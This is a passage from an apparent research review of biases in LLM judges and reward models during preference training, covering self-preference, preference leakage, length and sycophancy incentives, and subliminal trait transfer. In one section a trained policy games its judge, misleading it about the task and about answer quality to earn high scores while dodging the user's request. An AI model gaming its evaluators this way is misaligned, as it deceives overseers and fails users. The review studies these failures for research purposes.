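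A summary has no answer key, so the judges' own summaries may have deserved some of those votes. Later researchers used maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where they could count only the undeserved votes, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out a remaining flaw. A judge can only cast an undeserved vote for its own answer on a question it got wrong, and models are often bad at judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves. A judge that is guessing will vote for a wrong answer about as often no matter who wrote it.

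To isolate self-preference, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the rival's correct answer, and had the judge vote again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% chance of winning, compared with about 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 19.3 points counts as self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same exam, the difference was close to zero.

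| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer (%) | Votes for another model's inferior answer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths problems | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

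The team repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The effect remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. The paper's introduction and conclusion make clear that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, although the abstract reads as if 89.6% did.

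The percentage is less dramatic than it sounds, because the older measure counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. The difference in points is more informative. Among the Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, it rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Developers often choose large judges, so an average over small and large ones may understate the bias they face. However, the 72B figure comes from only 50 wrong answers, because large models get few questions wrong.

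GPT-4's strongly negative result also needs caution because its stand-ins (Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3) were all newer models, and their losing summaries may have been better than its own. Across all the judges, though, the stand-ins' overall win rates correlated closely with the judges' own (0.85), so poor matching probably doesn't explain the main result.

If most undeserved votes come from random guessing, they are closer to label noise than to systematic bias, and so do less harm in training. But a judge that can't solve a problem may instead pick the longer or more confident-sounding answer, and its errors would then favour such answers even though authorship plays no part.

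### Studies that still find the bias

Several studies from 2026 still report self-preference, and their designs deal with the objection about uncertainty to different degrees.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges check answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program should pass, so running the program gave the correct verdict. The team divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own programs on tests they had failed by the rate at which it did so for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

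Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges were clearly above 1, and the largest ratio was about 1.5. A judge with a high ratio can still make few errors, as GPT-5 did when it gave the right verdict on 97% of the LiveCodeBench tests.

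Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies strongly to the figure of 20. GPT-5's failed programs are all for problems it couldn't fully solve. A small Gemma model fails many problems that GPT-5 can solve, and those failures should be much easier for GPT-5 to spot.

To check for a version of this problem, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between 7 and 15 in the three groups that included failed tests for it to judge. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, and neither figure is clearly different from 1.

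This answers the objection only in part, because a program that is easy for the average judge may still be hard for GPT-5. If GPT-5 misread the problem when writing the program, it may make the same mistake when marking it. A closer match to the answer-swap test would compare GPT-5's verdicts on its own failed programs with its verdicts on other models' failed programs for the same problem. The explanation matters less for training, though, because the error rewards faulty programs whether or not the judge recognises them as its own.

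Judges also rate their own medical answers generously. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five judges, adjusting for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges and outside judges ranked the judges' own medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and seven of eight still did so without a rubric.

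Both medical comparisons keep the answer fixed and change the judge, whereas Roytburg and colleagues did the reverse. Keeping the answer fixed rules out the possibility that the judge preferred its own answer because it was better, at least if the outside judges are reliable. It doesn't rule out a difference in taste between judges. A model that gives more weight than the others to telling patients when to see a doctor will write answers with more such advice and also rank those answers higher, even if authorship has no effect on its verdicts.

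### Equal quality, mixed results

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own answers over others of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers of equal quality, in both orders, and the team counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted a baseline calculated from the same judge's comparisons of other models' answers.

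LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. On average, the models favoured their own answers by less than two points.

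This design deals well with uncertainty, because the baseline shows how often the same judge gives a consistent verdict on equally good answers. The baseline probably doesn't remove preferences for length and style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. It covers every pair of other models' answers from both sides, so on average it equals half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, whatever features those verdicts favour. A judge that prefers lists would therefore appear to favour itself if it writes lists, and to favour other models if it writes plain paragraphs. Such preferences could explain why the results go in both directions.

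Llama 3.2 3B's near-zero result is also misleading. The model chose the same answer in both orders in only about 1% of the baseline pairs, so it had almost no consistent preferences that could show a bias.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having models choose sentences from a shared list instead of writing their own. They gave ten models 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model picked the 20 it rated most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Even without differences in wording, a simple classifier could identify the selecting model from its choices 51% of the time, compared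 with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when two judges that gave almost everything similar scores were excluded. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them also found no significant average effect, although individual judges differed considerably.

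The team then told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, which scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's. The actual source made no measurable difference. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

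The judge scored the same selection under both labels, so neither quality nor uncertainty can explain this result. It is the cleanest evidence that changing the stated author can change a verdict. The effect was also present, but weaker, when the judges scored research proposals on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points and novelty scores by slightly more, but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

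The experiment is less informative about judges that don't know who wrote an answer, which is the usual situation in preference training. Chae and colleagues removed the models' wording, which is the most likely way for a judge to recognise its own output, so the lack of self-preference in the unlabelled test may not apply to ordinary text. The labelled test is more relevant to systems in which a model revises its own draft, since the prompt may identify the draft as the model's own work.

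Hiding the author's name isn't enough to solve the problem either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8% instead of increasing it. A model's name has a reputation attached and also shows whether the judge wrote the answer, which may be why the two experiments found effects in different directions.

### A taste for predictable text

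In many training runs, the policy writes all the answers that the judge compares. If the judge is also the policy and adds a fixed bonus to its own answers, every answer gets the same bonus, which cancels in both GRPO and preference pairs. This kind of self-preference matters mainly when the answers come from several models, as in UltraFeedback, or when the judge later compares the trained model with other models.

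A preference for familiar text wouldn't cancel out across the policy's answers, because some are more familiar to the judge than others. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that such a preference explains why judges favour their own outputs. They found that judges give higher scores than people do to text the judges can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, because it generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability.

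Preference training might strengthen this tendency, because it makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing as a judge, original answers would be chosen less often. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this by following two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories, and at every stage of training, each model judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

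The writing did become more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, surprisal per token was 7–9% lower for stories from the trained OLMo-2 models than for those from the OLMo-2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24–25%.

The judges changed much less. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points in a typical pair, with length held fixed, and the fully trained model favoured it by about 2.8 points. The estimates for Zephyr favoured the less predictable story, and did so more strongly with training. Given the uncertainty in the data, any growth in the preference for predictable stories could be as large as about 2.7 points on a typical pair and about 5 on the widest pairs.

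This is good evidence against the idea that preference training makes models strongly prefer predictable writing. It doesn't test self-preference directly, because no judge rated stories by a model from its own family. Each pair also compared stories from two stages of training, so a preference for predictable text is hard to separate from a preference for text by trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build better pairs from one model's stories, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent, and a judge could reasonably rate them lower for that reason.

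Pombal and colleagues also found evidence against predictability as the main cause. In their data, self-preference was more closely related to answer length and the judge's ability to recognise its own work.

Training did affect the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, the trained models could no longer reliably choose a real story over the same words in random order. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, but when asked which was better, it chose the real story 88% of the time.

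### Preference leakage

The remaining kind of favouritism is preference leakage, which Li and colleagues define for a student model trained on data that another model wrote. Leakage occurs when a judge related to the writer scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. The related judge can be the writer itself, a model linked to it by inheritance or a member of its family. The extra score should come from superficial features, such as style or format, that the student picked up from the data.

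In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from the base versions, which had not yet learned to imitate other chatbots. The three large models judged the fine-tuned models against one another on 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

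To calculate the leakage score for two large models, i and j, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to i's student against j's student. The average of the two judges' win rates for i's student is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

and the score is

½ · ( [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) )

Each half shows how far a judge's win rate for its own student is above the two judges' average, as a share of that average.

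On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student a higher win rate than the other judge did. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. Each judge scored its own student 9.15 points above the two judges' average for that student. This gap is 19.9% of the average for GPT-4o's student (45.95%) and 16.9% of the average for Gemini's (54.05%), and the mean of those two percentages is 18.4%.

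| Large models compared | Student | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen | 1.0 | 2.3 |

All the large leakage scores come from pairs that include Gemini. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost no leakage with either student, and its score with Mistral as the student is slightly negative on Arena-Hard.

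### Bias or disagreement

The score can't show which judge is biased. Each judge's win rates for the two students add up to 100%, so the score depends only on the win rates the two judges gave GPT-4o's student, which were 55.1% from GPT-4o and 36.8% from Gemini. These are 18.3 points apart, and when two students are closely matched, the score is almost the same as this gap. It would be 18.4% whether people gave that student 55%, which would mean the error was Gemini's, or 37%, which would mean it was GPT-4o's.

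Its sign carries some information, because two judges that disagreed for unrelated reasons would favour each other's students about as often as their own, and 11 of the 12 scores are positive. But the scores aren't independent, because they all involve the same three judges. Gemini alone could produce the pattern if it has unusual preferences that also shape its writing. Its students would learn that style and Gemini would score it highly, even if GPT-4o and Llama had no such bias.

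Three human annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the team took the majority vote. The annotators agreed with one another 78.6% of the time on average. Compared with these votes, Gemini strongly favoured its own students, GPT-4o favoured its own less, and Llama showed the weakest bias. The judges' scores are therefore unlikely to reflect only harmless disagreement. But a win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so the order of the three judges is less certain than Gemini's bias.

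Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the writer of the training data. They used Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a combination that had already scored high, so the results may not be typical. The average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6% when each judge had written the data itself. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the models that wrote the data, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the first students wrote training data for a second generation of students, the score was still 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with new ones.

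The decline fits the idea that leakage depends on relatedness. But the oldest judges were also the weakest, and more random errors would shrink the gap between two judges even if their preferences stayed the same.

Leakage doesn't seem to require that judges recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, the judges did little or no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to do this picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traces of the model each student had learned from.

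Some of those traces were stylistic. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, another model rewrote the answers while keeping their meaning. Removing stylistic habits lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, which means that much of that gap must have another source.

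In the main experiment, the students picked up the large models' preferences by imitating their answers. Li and colleagues also tested preference labels, which are closer to AI feedback. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of existing answers, and used DPO to train one student on each set of labels. The average leakage score was 5.2% with preference labels, compared with 23.6% with imitation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the score with preference labels was 2.7%, small enough to be due to chance.

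One pair of judges and one round of training can't show that labels are always safer than answers. Developers also often take both from the same model, as Sharma and colleagues did in some of their experiments. A low leakage score for labels alone is then little reassurance, because the student has already learned the judge's style from those answers.

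## Do length, formatting and other visible biases reach the trained model?

Many of a judge's possible biases concern countable features, such as an answer's length, bullet points or bold phrases. These biases affect users only if the labels reward the feature and training then makes the policy produce more of it. Experiments on both steps show that biases towards length and formatting do reach the policy, but the strength of a bias in the labels poorly predicts how much the policy changes.

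### Biases that people share

In a study by Dubois and colleagues, crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time. Crowdworkers chose answers with lists 69% of the time, and simulated annotators chose them 63% of the time.

The simulator therefore reproduced most of the crowdworkers' preference for length and slightly understated their preference for lists. The bonus b in the earlier calculation measures only how the judge differs from people. If these percentages reflected only a preference for each feature, b would be about 0.09 for length and −0.27 for lists, and training on the simulator's labels should produce fewer lists than training on the crowdworkers' labels. But the percentages don't measure pure bias, because a longer answer often contains more useful information.

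Answers grew longer under both kinds of feedback. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 when choosing the best of 16 answers and about 637 after PPO. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model named them in one sentence, while the model trained with PPO wrote a numbered list explaining each one.

Replacing the LLM with crowdworkers would not have prevented this, because the simulator copied much of its length bias from human preferences. But people did not prefer a model just because its answers were longer. The PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels also wrote longer answers, and crowdworkers liked it no better than the starting model. It had apparently learned to write longer answers but little else that raters reward.

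Whether a preference for longer answers counts as the judge's own bias also depends on the people it replaces. In the comparisons of scientific answers that Hou and colleagues analysed, three of four judges favoured longer answers, but the researchers who voted did not. A judge that favours longer answers could therefore be a good substitute for Alpaca's crowdworkers but not for those researchers.

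### What current reward models favour

Labels often influence the policy through a reward model, so it matters which biases remain in the reward model after it learns from the labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four are recent, three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

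To test for length bias, the team had a Llama model solve school maths problems. For each problem, they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had Llama pad the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should prefer the correct one equally often whether or not it is padded.

To test for overconfidence, the team added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers. To test for sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion to the user's question and counted how often the reward model then preferred the wrong answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

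The last measurement compared the reward with the writing styles of ten language models. For each model, the team calculated how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the other nine did, and correlated this with the reward. The table gives the average absolute correlation.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded (points) | Change when it is hedged (points) | Agreement with a wrong user (%) | Correlation with a model's style |
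|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43 | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31 | 0.11 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58 | 0.08 |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. It could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that one was padded. The newer models are biased against longer answers. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56% when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating training data to remove the bias toward length, which seems to have overcorrected.

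All five models gave higher rewards to longer answers across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, even though the newer ones penalise length in some other settings. The correlation between length and reward ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and was 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures mix different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, and when Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation was only 0.10. A developer who checks a reward model for length bias should therefore compare answers to the same prompt.

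The penalty for hedging is more worrying because it applies to wrong answers too. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set, the reward model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged version higher less than 1% of the time. Such rewards give a policy an incentive to sound certain whether or not it is right.

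The style correlations were weak on average, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the rankings. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4–16% of the variation. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, but the correlations suggest that a reward model can favour the style of a particular model family, as the LLM judges in the leakage experiments seemed to do.

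AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators often preferred whichever answer came first, but a policy can't learn to exploit this because it doesn't control where its answer appears. If the software shuffles the order, the bias affects every kind of answer equally and only adds noise to the labels. A policy could learn a position bias when the prompt itself offers a choice, since it does control which option it picks. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D, the reward models' accuracy changed, with a standard deviation across positions of 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa and 1 to 17 points for the newer models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others tended to favour the first over the last.

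Fein and colleagues trained no policies, so their figures describe what training would reward. Another team followed similar biases into the trained model.

### From labels to longer, bolder answers

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained two chatbots, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, on labels from reward models. Each chatbot wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The team then ran one pass of DPO with β = 0.1.

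They did this with three reward models: GRM (2B parameters), FsfairX (7B) and INF (70B). For each set of labels, they calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of a given feature, leaving out pairs where the two were equal. The table compares those shares with the average features of Gemma's answers to the MT-Bench questions, before and after training. Each bold phrase has two markers, one at each end.

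| Source of labels | Longer answer preferred (%) | Length after training (characters) | Answer with more bold preferred (%) | Bold markers after training | Paragraph breaks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | – | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| GRM | 54.9 | 1,538 | 65.3 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| FsfairX | 63.2 | 1,612 | 67.1 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| INF | 50.8 | 1,669 | 66.8 | 19.8 | 8.1 |

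Answers became 16–26% longer and used 26–43% more bold text. Paragraph breaks increased by about 10% with GRM's labels but hardly changed with FsfairX's. Length grew less than in AlpacaFarm, probably because Gemma was already a wordy chatbot, whereas AlpacaFarm's starting model wrote only a few sentences.

The changes are also far smaller than the theoretical formula would suggest. If GRM's 65% preference for bold text were pure bias, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the answer with more bold text, relative to the other answer, by more than 500. One pass of DPO evidently leaves the model far from that policy.

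The labels also poorly predicted the size of each change. INF preferred the longer answer in barely half of the pairs, yet training on its labels produced the longest answers. That share may hide part of the bias, because it ignores how much longer the preferred answers were. DPO also tends to lengthen answers, as Shinoda and colleagues note. Exclamation marks followed no clear pattern. GRM and INF both preferred the answer with more of them in about two-thirds of pairs, but the average number per answer rose slightly after training on GRM's labels and fell slightly after training on INF's. Gemma used fewer than one exclamation mark for every two answers, so these changes may be due to chance.

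There is good evidence that the labels caused at least part of the change in length. The team repeated the GRM experiment with the same prompts, candidate answers and algorithm, but subtracted a penalty for length from GRM's scores. The longer answer then won only 26% of pairs, and the trained model's answers shrank to 1,194 characters, shorter than before training. With the same penalty on FsfairX's scores, the longer answer won 41% of pairs, but the trained model's answers were still slightly longer than Gemma's original ones. Labels that favour neither longer nor shorter answers may therefore still produce a wordier model.

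The extra length also raised the scores in the final test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FsfairX's labels raised Gemma's win rate from 40.2% to 58.6%, a gain of 18.4 points. The gain was only 7.0 points on a corrected score that estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. For Llama, the correction reduced the gain from 17.7 points to 11.7. No people judged the trained models, so even the corrected figures can't show how much of the improvement users would notice.

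### A gender bias added on purpose

Researchers who measure natural biases don't know exactly how biased the labels are. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known amount of gender bias to a set of labels.

They had to recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description of a person appeared twice, once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's. A recommendation counted as stereotyped if it gave the female-dominated job to a woman or the male-dominated job to a man.

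The experiment had the following steps:

1. A language model chose between two recommendations for each of 400 prompts, which gave 400 preference pairs.
2. Whenever the choice went against the stereotype, the team flipped the label with probability q, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.
3. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on each version of the labels.
4. Each reward model chose one of two ready-made answers for 2,000 new prompts, and the team fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers.
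5. The policy wrote its own recommendations for people who had not appeared in training.

Before any flips, 52–58% of the labels agreed with the stereotype, depending on which model supplied them. If that share is 55%, setting q to 0.4 raises it to 73% by changing 18% of the labels, all towards the stereotype. AlpacaFarm flipped a larger share of labels, 25%, but without favouring any kind of answer.

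The bias passed through the reward models into the policies. As q increased, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially, with similar results for all three policies (GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B). A reward model built from separately scored behaviours passed on much less of the bias.

The policies also became more stereotyped when they recommended films. Gaebler and colleagues paired films rated higher by men than by women with films rated higher by women than by men, and asked which one to suggest to a friend with a given name. The biased labels contained no films, so a developer who tested the policy only on the kind of prompt in those labels would miss some of the damage.

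The selection method may have strengthened the effect. If a reward model always scores the stereotyped job slightly higher, it will always select that job, and the policy will be trained only on stereotyped examples of the task. The biased task also made up about 90% of the fine-tuning data, and the same labels might have a weaker effect in a real mixture of tasks. However, the test was milder than ordinary preference training in one way, because the policy imitated a fixed set of answers and did not search for new ones that would score higher.

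The study also found a bias that nobody had added. Sycophancy counted in an answer's favour in Gemma's rankings, even though Gemma's prompt included Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. The team found this by scoring the answers on 89 behaviours and estimating how much each behaviour contributed to the rankings. Given the same constitution, sycophancy made almost no difference to Qwen's rankings and counted against an answer in GPT-OSS's, so the incentives depended on the judge.

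Penalising sycophancy more heavily in training made the models less sycophantic. The team asked each model to rate the same piece of writing after the user had said they liked it and again after the user had said they disliked it, and the two ratings differed less when the penalty was stronger. This also held for written arguments, although the models had trained only on feedback about poems and maths solutions. Similarly, when the reward favoured conservative arguments over liberal ones, the models became more conservative, even on topics the team had left out of training.

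### When the judge reasons before scoring

All of these tests measured only features the researchers had chosen in advance. A policy may also raise its score in ways they didn't measure. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran the most detailed experiment on this problem.

The team measured both the judges and the policies against gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores.

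Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The reasoning judges were trained in two stages, first to imitate the reasoning that the standard judge had written before each score, and then with reinforcement learning. The reward for each score was 1 − (error)²/81, so a score that was off by three marks still received 0.89.

The finished judges scored the answers of three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The policies were trained with GRPO on prompts the judges had not seen, and wrote eight answers to each. The standard judge periodically scored their answers to another 1,000 prompts.

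Policies trained with judges that didn't reason over-optimised, whereas those trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the standard judge. The team also tried several variants. The table lists each judge's agreement with the standard judge (Krippendorff's alpha, measured before any policy training) and the result of training on that judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the standard judge | Standard judge's verdict on the trained policies |
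|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Scores collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the standard judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Scores collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the standard judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Scores collapsed |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 0.860 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
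| 8B, short reasoning | 0.799 | Severe over-optimisation |

Agreement would have been a bad way to choose among these judges. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to collapse. The 4B reasoning judge and the 8B judge that never saw the standard's reasoning had almost identical agreement, but the policies trained on them ended up at opposite extremes.

### High scores for useless answers

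The reasoning judges were a success by the standard judge's scores, but the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge won by manipulating judges instead of doing its task. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected used the same strategy, which misled the judge about both the task and the quality of the answer.

The judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulation because the team had seen similar behaviour in early trials. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, but the standard judge still gave the answers high scores.

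The policy won 90% of creative writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Those scores were close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of o3, a far stronger OpenAI model. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long.

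Those scores already included Arena-Hard's style adjustment, which is meant to offset the effects of length and formatting. Correcting for these known biases did not help because this policy was exploiting a different weakness. Not every policy found a weakness that carried over so well. The two Qwen policies trained with the reasoning judges that scored single answers did much worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy.

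### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples whose answers came from a range of existing language models, none of which had been trained to score highly with the judge being tested. Their agreement rate therefore applies to ordinary answers, not to those of a policy that reinforcement learning has moved towards whatever the judge overrates.

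Suppose a judge is perfect except that it always gives a 9 to one kind of bad answer, and that one answer in 1,000 is of this kind. A test with 738 examples has a 48% chance of containing no such answers, and a single one would hardly change the agreement rate. But the policy writes more than a million answers over 1,200 training steps, so it will almost certainly produce some of this kind, and each time it does, training makes them more common.

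The reasoning judges' better results probably reflect weaknesses they shared with the standard judge rather than better judgement. They had learned from the standard judge's own reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses along with its strengths. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in the small judge would then also get high scores from the standard judge. Judges that learned to reason without seeing the standard judge's reasoning had different weaknesses, and the standard judge could detect answers that exploited them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results in the table.

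A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence when that judge helped to train the first. Here the second judge gave undeserved high scores even though it was much larger than the first.

The study has no human ratings to use as a standard. Users would clearly dislike an answer that avoids their request, but the slow early improvement of the policies trained with reasoning judges may have been real. The policies trained with the other judges also improved before they collapsed. Human ratings at regular intervals could show whether stopping training early would have produced a better model than the original, and whether the standard judge's scores began to fall at the same point as people's. People did not notice AlpacaFarm's ten-point simulated gain, which is a reason not to assume either.

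The study also cannot show how newer judges would perform, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025. A more capable judge might recognise the manipulation, but a more capable policy might also find a subtler way to manipulate it.

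## Can a judge pass on traits that its labels do not show?

A developer can check preference pairs for a bias towards length, bold text or stereotyped jobs, because those features appear in the answers. A hidden trait would be harder to detect. Suppose a judge with a strong preference for owls compares answers that have nothing to do with animals. Someone reading the pairs would find nothing wrong, yet training on them might make the policy more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Experiments from 2026 show that this can happen, but the effects are mostly small and the judges work differently from the ones developers normally use.

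### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls", and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

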